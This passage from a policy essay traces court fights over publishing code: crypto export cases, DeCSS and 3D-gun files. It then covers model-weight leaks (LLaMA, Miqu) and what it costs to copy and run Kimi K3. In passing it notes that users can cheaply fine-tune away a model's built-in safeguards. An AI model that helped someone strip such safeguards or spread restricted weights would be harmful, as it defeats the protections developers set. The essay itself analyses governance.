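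The exemption allowed the government to argue in court that it was restricting a tool and leaving scientific discussion alone. Karn, Bernstein and Junger each challenged that argument.

### Karn

In 1994, the network engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether it restricted the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains working source code for several ciphers. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department classified the disk as a munition. Karn sued, and on 22 March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government.

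Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code is speech, and asked why the government was restricting it. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, and didn't object to anything the code expressed. Richey therefore applied a version of intermediate scrutiny, the easier of the two tests for laws that burden speech. To pass, a law must serve an important government interest and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

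Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing because the same algorithms were already available abroad. This was probably his best point, but Richey declined to examine it, reasoning that the president should judge the danger of letting encryption spread, as a matter of foreign policy. Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn admitted that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

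The decision has little legal force now. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court endorsed or rejected Richey's reasoning. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had moved to the Commerce Department. In February 1999 a new judge agreed to hear evidence, which Karn called good news in *The Applied Cryptography Case*. When the government relaxed the rules the next year, Karn let the case end as moot.

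### Bernstein

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can work back to the original. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a method called Snuffle that used a hash function to encrypt messages. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

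The district court found the State Department's rules unconstitutional in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher rejected the idea that expression loses its protection if it has any practical function. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

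The rules then failed the test for a prior restraint. The only standard for refusing a licence was that officials thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. An application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The government did not argue that publication would cause the direct and immediate harm that Justice Stewart had required in the Pentagon Papers case.

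The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher took no position on object code, said that much software is surely not expressive, and did not decide whether a licensing system with clear standards, deadlines and court review would be constitutional. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mostly a tool, because very few of the people who receive it can read it and most just want to protect their messages. Fletcher had the better argument about Snuffle, which could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function and compiled it, but a finished program like PGP would have been a harder case for her.

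The panel's opinion is no longer law, because Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it on 30 September 1999 when he ordered a larger group of judges to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that officials would not enforce several parts of them, and a year later Judge Marilyn Hall Patel relied on those assurances to dismiss the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes Patel as saying that Bernstein could return to court if the government made a concrete threat.

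So nobody won a final ruling on the later regulations. Rozenshtein notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that other courts still widely cite the withdrawn opinion. They may find its reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

### Junger

Peter Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted his course website to include encryption programs he had written. He also worried that export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under its encryption controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled code. The district court ruled against him, holding that encryption code was too functional for the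 First Amendment to protect.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. He said that what code does when it runs still matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. He pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. But he said that national security can outweigh protected speech, and that the evidence so far did not settle which should prevail.

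Junger had won a ruling that source code is protected speech, but the court did not strike the rules down. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the government's newly rewritten regulations. Junger then settled. In comments reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he explained that he thought the new rules were constitutionally questionable too, but did not want to risk the victory he already had. The decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it became the leading case on encryption code after *Bernstein* was withdrawn.

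The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, identified a weakness in its reasoning early on: nearly everything conveys information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone one, but that hardly makes selling padlocks a form of speech. Martin's approach is easier to defend if it gives highly functional code only weak protection. Whether it would cover a file of model weights, which even experts can't read as they read source code, is a separate question.

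### Why the rules changed in 2000

The White House announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, and it took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post free, publicly available source code online without a review if they notified the government by email. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) kept the restrictions on seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism and still required licences for many sales to foreign governments.

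The court cases probably explain the exemption for source code. The White House made its announcement four months after the government lost before the Ninth Circuit panel and two weeks before the court withdrew the opinion. The exemption covered what Karn, Bernstein and Junger most wanted to do. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* describes this as a deliberate strategy in which the government eased its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down and promised not to prosecute people the rules still covered. That fits the sequence of events, although the official explanation for the exemption mentioned the growth of open-source software instead.

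Litigation is a poor explanation for the rest of the changes. The largest one let companies sell strong encryption products around the world, and no court had ordered it. The official reasons were mostly commercial, including electronic commerce and new opportunities for American firms abroad. Companies had also warned that the European Union might soon let its own exporters trade encryption freely among a group of friendly countries. The government promised that Americans would not be at a disadvantage, and in October 2000 it further eased exports to the EU and eight other countries. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Citigroup were among those that sent the Bureau of Export Administration comments on the January rule.

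Encryption had been available abroad for years without changing the policy. Clinton declared in 1996 that exports could harm the country even if comparable products were on sale elsewhere, and he refused to let courts examine the question. *The Applied Cryptography Case* notes that the code on Karn's disk had been on foreign websites for years while the government still forbade its export. By 1999, the prospect of losing sales to foreign products seems to have mattered more than their availability. Commercial pressure was therefore probably the main cause of the change, and foreign competition gave the companies their strongest argument. This is only the likeliest reading, because the surviving documents don't show how officials weighed these pressures.

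### What the controls delayed

The government lost control of the ideas almost at once, but it restricted exports of strong encryption products for more than two decades after Diffie and Hellman published. The restrictions depended mainly on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Under the 1996 rules, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could get approval in a week. A company could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if it promised to develop "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Stronger products without key recovery needed case-by-case approval.

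These limits did not apply to sales inside the United States. But a company that sold a program worldwide had to either make a weaker version for export or weaken the product for everyone, so the rules could also limit encryption at home.

The NSA had also worked on the Data Encryption Standard, the national standard that banks and businesses used, in the 1970s. It wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, which gave an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as with 64 bits. The NSA needed no power to censor anyone to influence standards, and Stanford Magazine considers this influence particularly effective because vendors hesitate to use anything non-standard.

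It is hard to say how much of the delay the government caused. Inman recalled that encryption spread much more slowly than he had feared, and so did less damage to intelligence gathering. He attributed the slow spread to a lack of demand outside governments. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that an intelligence agency can exploit. Both explanations are plausible, but the effects of weak demand and export controls are hard to separate, because few people look for protection that ordinary products don't offer.

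In the terms used earlier for open-weight models, this was release without wide use. It suited the NSA, which could read more messages if most people didn't encrypt them. It gave much less protection against a foreign government or criminal group willing to find the code. It also left American companies more exposed to spying, and Inman later came to share this concern. After thieves took parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

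## DVD decryption and gun files that courts ordered removed

The encryption cases produced no binding decision that the government could make someone take code offline. In two later disputes, one over a program that unlocks DVDs and the other over files for printing guns, the side that wanted removal often won, but the code stayed available.

### What DeCSS did

When film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, they encrypted the films with the Content Scramble System, or CSS. A player needed a set of secret keys to decrypt a disc. The studios licensed these keys to manufacturers, who had to keep them confidential and prevent film data from reaching a recording device. Every licensed player therefore contained keys that had to stay secret for CSS to work.

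In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed software player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a DVD and let the user save the film as an ordinary file. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit's ruling on the program, Johansen was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had none. But anyone could copy the file, shrink it with free software and send it over the internet. Sending it over a fast university network took between three minutes and six hours.

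Johansen posted only object code, the machine-readable form. Within months other people were circulating source code too. In November 1999 Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, put both forms on its website with an article about them. He argued that a journalist has to show the evidence, and that leaving out the code would be like running a story about a picture without the picture. By then hundreds of other sites were posting DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding that the sites remove it, and some refused.

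Eight studios sued in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans offering the public any tool designed mainly to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. Within days Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down. Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it. In August Kaplan made the order permanent and extended it to the links.

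### How the court upheld the order

Corley lost his appeal to the Second Circuit in November 2001, but Judge Jon Newman's opinion agreed with him that code can be speech. Newman reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. Programmers learn from reading one another's programs, and because experienced programmers can also read object code, he included it too, though the *Bernstein* panel had taken no position on it.

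Corley wanted the court to treat code like any other set of instructions. Newman disagreed, because a person has to read, understand and act on a blueprint but can run DeCSS with a click. He concluded that code has an expressive part and a functional part, and that the government needs less justification to regulate the functional part. He relied on Kaplan's argument that publishing DeCSS was closely enough linked to the piracy that followed to justify stopping publication. A copyright owner could once trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but everyone who received DeCSS could pass on a perfect copy.

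A law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Newman held that the copyright law was content-neutral because it targeted only the program's ability to unlock DVDs, and would have applied in the same way if nobody could learn anything from reading the program. He compared it to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

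The order therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. Newman found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and that this interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas. The test also required that the order not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Punishing only the people who misused DeCSS would have burdened less speech, but under intermediate scrutiny the government doesn't have to choose the option that restricts speech least. Corley had also not suggested any way to share the program's ideas without spreading the tool.

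The links were a harder question because a link both tells readers an address and takes them there. Kaplan worried that a broad ban would scare website owners away from ordinary linking. He required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew DeCSS was on the other site, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked to it to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a strict test. Corley's lawyers had argued that a court could not stop a newspaper from printing the addresses of shops that sell obscene books. Newman answered that the authorities can act against a bookshop before it has sold many of them, but a file can spread around the world before they act.

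That answer also counts against the order. If a file spreads too fast to catch, removing it from one magazine's website months later will do little good. In *Junger*, a year earlier, the Sixth Circuit had said the government must show that its rule would directly reduce a real harm. Newman didn't ask how much piracy the order would prevent while so many other sites offered the same program. Kaplan had admitted that DeCSS was widely available, and he had only indirect evidence that it was increasing piracy, such as a rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs. He hoped the ruling would put other people on notice. Under the Second Circuit's approach, an order can pass intermediate scrutiny without doing much to stop the copying.

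### What happened to the copies

The order applied only to Corley and his company, so the other copies, or mirrors, stayed online. Programmers also began publishing DeCSS in forms that looked more and more like ordinary speech. The computer scientist David Touretzky collected many of them in an online *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*, which became an exhibit at Corley's trial. Corley's supporters wore T-shirts printed with decryption code. In 2001 the programmer Phil Carmody raised the question of whether a court could ban a number when he found a 1,401-digit prime that, written in binary, is a compressed file of the source code.

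Newman's opinion contains a fairly good reply, which is that a T-shirt doesn't decrypt anything at the click of a mouse. But somebody could type in the code from the shirt, much as volunteers abroad had recreated PGP by scanning its printed code. These stunts probably did little to spread DeCSS, which anyone could download from a mirror. They also worked only because the program was so short, and the weights of a large language model wouldn't fit on a shirt.

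In 2007 an even shorter secret got out, a 32-character key that hobbyists had found for AACS, the newer encryption system on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The organisation that licensed AACS demanded that websites remove it. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key, but users reposted it faster than staff could delete it, and Digg stopped deleting the posts that night. The licensing organisation could also change the key on future discs, but hobbyists found the replacement within weeks, and the old key still worked on the old discs.

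### The State Department and the Liberator

Cody Wilson, a former law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to publish files for making guns at home. Some files are for 3D printers and others for computer-controlled milling machines, which carve parts out of metal. The best known are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. According to *The Liberator*, from London's V&A museum, Wilson test-fired the pistol on 6 May 2013 and released the files the next day. People downloaded them 100,000 times in the first two days.

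On 8 May the State Department, without a court order, told the company to take the files down. As with encryption, officials treated posting the files online as an export that required a licence. A deliberate violation could bring up to twenty years in prison. Wilson agreed to clear the company's own servers, but he told *Forbes* that removing the files from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*.

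Wilson was right about the published files. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that all of them were still on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. A dissenting judge put the downloads at "hundreds of thousands", without saying over what period. The State Department had needed only about a day, compared with the roughly four months the studios took to get their first order against DeCSS, but it was still too slow to stop the files from spreading.

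The demand had much more effect on files the company had not yet published. Defense Distributed posted nothing new while it waited for permission, and officials took nearly two years to decide that most of its files needed a licence. The files it held back included those for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part that federal law treats as the firearm.

Defense Distributed sued and asked the courts to suspend the licensing rule until the case was over. The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one. Judge Eugene Davis reasoned that wrongly keeping the rule would deprive the company of its rights for a time, while any files posted during a wrongful suspension would stay online "essentially forever". He did not decide whether the files were speech. The company had argued that the restriction was pointless because copies were already on The Pirate Bay. Davis cited those copies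 as proof that the damage from new files would be permanent.

Judge Warren had made a similar comparison when he blocked the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, and it has the same weakness here. Online publication is nearly always irreversible, so a government that claims a security interest could win a preliminary ruling almost every time. The "temporary" loss can last for years, and for Defense Distributed it had already lasted three. Davis's argument is reasonable for the milling files, which few people outside the company had. But it gives hardly any reason to keep the Liberator files off the company's website, and Davis wrote that most of the potential harm lay in future files.

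Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the rule was a content-based prior restraint and should face strict scrutiny. In March 2017, the full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case (*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, 2017). The Supreme Court then denied the company's petition, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al.*

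### The settlement and the states

As late as April 2018, the federal government was still arguing that printed guns posed unique threats to world peace, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Later that year it settled with the company, agreeing to alter the munitions list temporarily and to send a letter authorising publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the change and persuaded a federal court to order the files taken down, as the digital-rights group EFF reported.

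New Jersey also acted on its own. That July, its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws, and by the end of the month the company had taken the files off its website. Through the autumn, it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions for printing a gun, unless the recipient was a licensed or registered manufacturer.

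The federal government tried again in January 2020 with a permanent rule that moved control of the files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This time 22 states and the District of Columbia sued. In March a judge in Seattle blocked the part of the rule covering 3D-printing files. Other parts went ahead, including the transfer of certain physical firearms to Commerce, according to a State Department notice reproduced by Justia (2021). The Ninth Circuit lifted the block in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) because it thought the courts had no authority to review the change, as Courthouse News reported. The decision took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

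The files' legal status changed repeatedly over eight years, and the federal appeals courts still had not decided whether the First Amendment covered them. The Fifth Circuit had ruled on the balance of harms, and the Ninth Circuit had ruled that it lacked authority to review the case.

### The 2026 ruling on functional code

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (12 February 2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not all code. This was the first appeals court ruling in the dispute on when code counts as speech. Under the ruling, the amendment does not protect code that only performs a function and has no expressive use or purpose. Restrictions on such code would not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny.

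Judge Cheryl Krause reached this result partly by rereading the older cases. She pointed out that *Corley* had treated code differently depending on its audience. Commands to a computer are never protected, messages to a program's users sometimes are, and code that one programmer shares with another can be speech. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because performing music is always expressive and a written score cannot carry out a task on its own. She found a closer parallel in navigation charts, which contain plenty of information but which courts have treated as products that people rely on, like a compass.

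Under this approach, a court must consider what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, and what it communicates to whom. The person claiming protection has to supply those facts. Defense Distributed had listed its file types and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, which Krause found too vague. The company had turned down a chance to add detail, so the court upheld the dismissal of its case without deciding whether files for printing guns are speech.

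The decision requires publishers of source code in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware to prove that their code expresses something, whereas source code starts out as protected speech in the states covered by *Junger*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the decision improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but that is true only compared with having no ruling at all.

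The ruling may be overturned. Defense Distributed (2026) filed a petition on 10 August asking the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness before the First Amendment covers it. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the court asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows no decision yet on whether the court will take the case.

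### What the orders changed

A court can lawfully order a publisher to delete a file and still have no power over the other people who hold copies. Corley and Defense Distributed both obeyed, but neither could delete anyone else's copy. Court orders had more effect on businesses. Courts in California stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software in 2004 and RealNetworks from selling a similar product in 2009. A company with customers and a bank account is much easier to find and punish than the owner of a mirror site, and it has more to lose. As a result, people still had to look up how to copy a DVD, when they could otherwise have bought software for it in an electronics shop.

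The orders also made the files harder to find and less convenient to get. Corley's readers lost both the program and a list of places to find it. Defense Distributed switched from instant downloads to sending its files by post. Since 2020 it has offered them online again, but it screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

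None of the courts measured how many people these obstacles stopped, so the number is hard to estimate. The obstacles probably mattered more for films than for guns. A studio gains a little each time a casual viewer finds copying too much trouble and buys the disc, so an order that deters half of the potential copiers is worth having. New Jersey was worried about people who want a gun that the police cannot trace. Such people have little reason to go through the company's screening when file-sharing sites have carried the Liberator since 2013.

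## Leaked model weights, from LLaMA to the present

LLaMA, the first powerful language model to leak, was far larger than DeCSS, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. The model filled more than 200 gigabytes, but its size hardly slowed its spread.

### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Few researchers had the computing power to train or run a large model, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), so the company offered them smaller ones that performed well. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use, a restriction Meta said would help prevent misuse.

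The restriction lasted a week. On Friday 3 March someone on the message board 4chan shared a torrent of the weights, which let people download the files from one another without a central server. The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said it would keep sharing models with approved researchers, according to Nellis's Reuters report *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

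The AI researcher Shawn Presser, who posts online as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. Among them was the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes later Presser had put a complete copy on Cloudflare's storage service, which charged nothing for downloads. Presser assumed that thousands of people then used it.

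Meta had probably sent each approved applicant a different link, so Presser thought the company could identify who had leaked the weights. Identifying the leaker might discourage others, but it could not undo the leak.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor for Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) named one repository, which held Presser's download script. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its copies, 403 in total. The torrent had no company behind it to respond to such a notice, and it stayed available.

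In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak regrettable but predictable (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its servers instead. Hosting the model this way would have let Meta keep control of the weights, but researchers would have had less freedom to examine the model's internals.

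### Ten days to a chatbot

The original LLaMA continued whatever text a user typed and was not a chatbot. Presser compared it to the autocomplete in an email program and guessed that turning LLaMA into something like ChatGPT might take a year or two.

A Stanford team got a good part of the way within a week of that interview. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, training it a little further on those examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers beat the OpenAI model's 90 times and lost 89 times. The five student authors judged the answers themselves and warned that the test was limited, but even a rough match was surprising for less than $600.

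The Alpaca team soon withdrew its public demonstration because of hosting costs and weak content filters, but the training recipe and data stayed public. The researchers asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, but anyone with the leaked LLaMA files could follow the recipe without permission.

Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records a single weekend's progress in running LLaMA on small devices. Programmers had reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to about 3.5 gigabytes by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantisation. It then ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token (a word or part of one). On 13 March it ran on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older phone needed only one second per token.

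### Meta's changes of mind

In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak may have encouraged Meta by showing how eagerly outsiders would improve its models, though how much it influenced the decision is unclear. Meta already had other reasons to favour openness. CyberScoop quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in the week after the leak that Facebook was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals. The senators also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

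Meta has since reversed itself twice. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was proprietary, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Zuckerberg presented the change as a response to Chinese competition. A company can change its policy on future models, but the Llama models stayed in circulation throughout.

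### Miqu, and what has leaked since

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. People who tried it noticed that it closely resembled the work of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

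LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through outsiders to whom the developers had given copies, so neither leak required a break-in. The developers' precautions, a personal link for LLaMA and a watermark for Miqu, were better suited to identifying a leaker than to stopping one.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have had its model weights stolen in 2025 or 2026, though there were lesser security failures. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The published code did not include the model's weights.

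In April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. It had restricted the model to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) relayed a claim that the group had used the model continuously since its release. David Lindner, a security executive, told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. But the reported intruders could only send the model questions. Anthropic still held the weights, so it could end the intruders' access once it found them.

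The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. Such a theft would also differ from an open release, since the thief would probably want to keep the weights to itself. The leaks that made weights public came from people who wanted to share them.

### Why nobody can undo a release

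Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that "open-weight AI models come with no undo button." This is partly because digital copies are perfect, so the thousandth copy of LLaMA works as well as the first. Downloaders can confirm that their copy is identical by computing a short fingerprint from the file and comparing it with the published one.

Torrents make copies of leaked weights hard to find and remove. Each person who downloads a piece can pass it on to others, so downloads get faster as more people join, and taking one computer offline removes only one source. If everyone stops sharing, the torrent stops working, but anyone who kept the file can start a new one.

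A website can block an exact copy by its fingerprint. But fine-tuning a model, or rounding its weights to fewer bits (quantising it), changes the fingerprint. A filter would have to recognise every altered version, including future ones. Users of Miqu, for example, soon converted its quantised files back to a standard format so they could train the model further.

The developer can't switch the model off remotely either. Anyone who has the weights can run them on an offline computer, using whatever software they choose. If the developer's software required permission to start, users could load the weights into other software.

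Built-in refusals and licence terms also become hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues note that users can cheaply train away a model's safeguards, and sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting the model for another purpose. They also cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. Meta can sue a large company that breaks its terms, but it can't enforce them against a foreign army.

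### Copying Kimi K3

LLaMA was small by current standards. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion of them. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model stores most of its weights in 4 bits, or half a byte. The file should therefore take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference probably comes from scaling factors that the 4-bit format adds for each small group of weights, and from parts of the model that use more bits.

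A 1-gigabit-per-second connection carries 125 megabytes per second, so transferring 1.4 terabytes takes 3.1 hours and the full file takes about 3.5. Many homes have connections a tenth as fast, which would need about a day and a half for the full file. The file fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive.

LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 130 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to transfer at the same speed. Kimi K3 has 43 times as many weights, but its file is only 12 times as large because each weight takes up less space.

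### Running Kimi K3

The cost of running a model depends heavily on memory, because the chips need quick access to all the weights. LLaMA's largest version fits on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. In 2023 Presser said that people usually ran it on eight A100 chips, at about $2 an hour each, but that one would do. One is enough if each weight takes one byte, for a total of 65 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the model shrinks to about 33 gigabytes and fits on two gaming graphics cards.

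Kimi K3 needs far more memory than LLaMA, though not much more arithmetic. It consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, and uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts, for each token. Each token therefore uses 104 billion weights, 1.6 times as many as in LLaMA. But the choice of experts changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to be kept in memory.

Users on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* settled on an estimate of about 1.75 terabytes of memory to run the model, the theoretical 1.4 terabytes plus a quarter for working space. That would take 22 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which would cost $550,000 to $660,000 at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Another user put a complete cluster at $1 million or more. Using the actual file size would raise the estimate to 1.95 terabytes, or 25 chips. Moonshot's page also lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Eight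 of those hold about 2.3 terabytes, so one server would be enough.

The cheapest suggestion for running Kimi K3 was to connect 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, for about $100,000. They would be much slower than data-centre chips, though perhaps fast enough for one person or a small group. The plan is plausible, but the user who proposed it had not yet tried it.

| | LLaMA, largest version | Kimi K3 |
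|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 65 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used for each token | 65 billion | 104 billion |
| File as released | 130 GB | 1.56 TB |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 17 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Hardware to run it | Two 80 GB chips, or two gaming cards at 4 bits | About 22 to 25 H100 chips, or one server with eight B300s |

These costs keep most people from running Kimi K3 on their own computers, but they are small for a company or government, and renting hardware for a short time costs even less. If H100s rented for $2 an hour, the price Presser gave for the older A100, 25 of them would cost $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. Someone with one dangerous project could afford that. A business serving millions of customers would need many such clusters running all the time.

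Most users will therefore go through a host. On the day Kimi K3 was released, Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Governments can regulate hosts, so the cost of hardware leaves them some control over ordinary use, though much less over a determined buyer with a private cluster.

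### Cheaper hardware and older models

Quantisation made LLaMA four times smaller within weeks, but it can't shrink Kimi K3 the same way, because Moonshot has already quantised the model and trained it to work well at 4 bits. Storing each weight in 2 bits would cut the file to about 700 gigabytes but would make the model's answers worse. Distilling it into a smaller model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, could save much more space, though the smaller model may lose some of the original's abilities.

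Falling hardware prices should weaken the limit more steadily. If prices for suitable machines halved every two and a half years, the $100,000 cluster would cost $25,000 after five years. That rate is only an illustration, and memory can temporarily become more expensive when demand exceeds supply. Second-hand chips also lower costs, and one participant in the Kimi discussion thought they might bring a data-centre cluster down to about $350,000, though probably no lower.

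As a model gets cheaper to run, it also falls further behind newer ones. LLaMA was the best public model in March 2023, and few people would choose it for serious work now. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. People who want the best tool tend to abandon old models voluntarily.

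This helps most where attackers compete with defenders. An old model that can find a certain kind of software flaw becomes less dangerous once programmers have used better models to fix those flaws. It helps much less where the harm requires only a fixed level of ability. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus could still do so ten years later, when many more people could afford to run it.

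### Would one project leak less than several?

Forethought gives two main reasons why a single national project might protect its weights better than several companies would. The project would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, as well as more money and better access to the government's security expertise.

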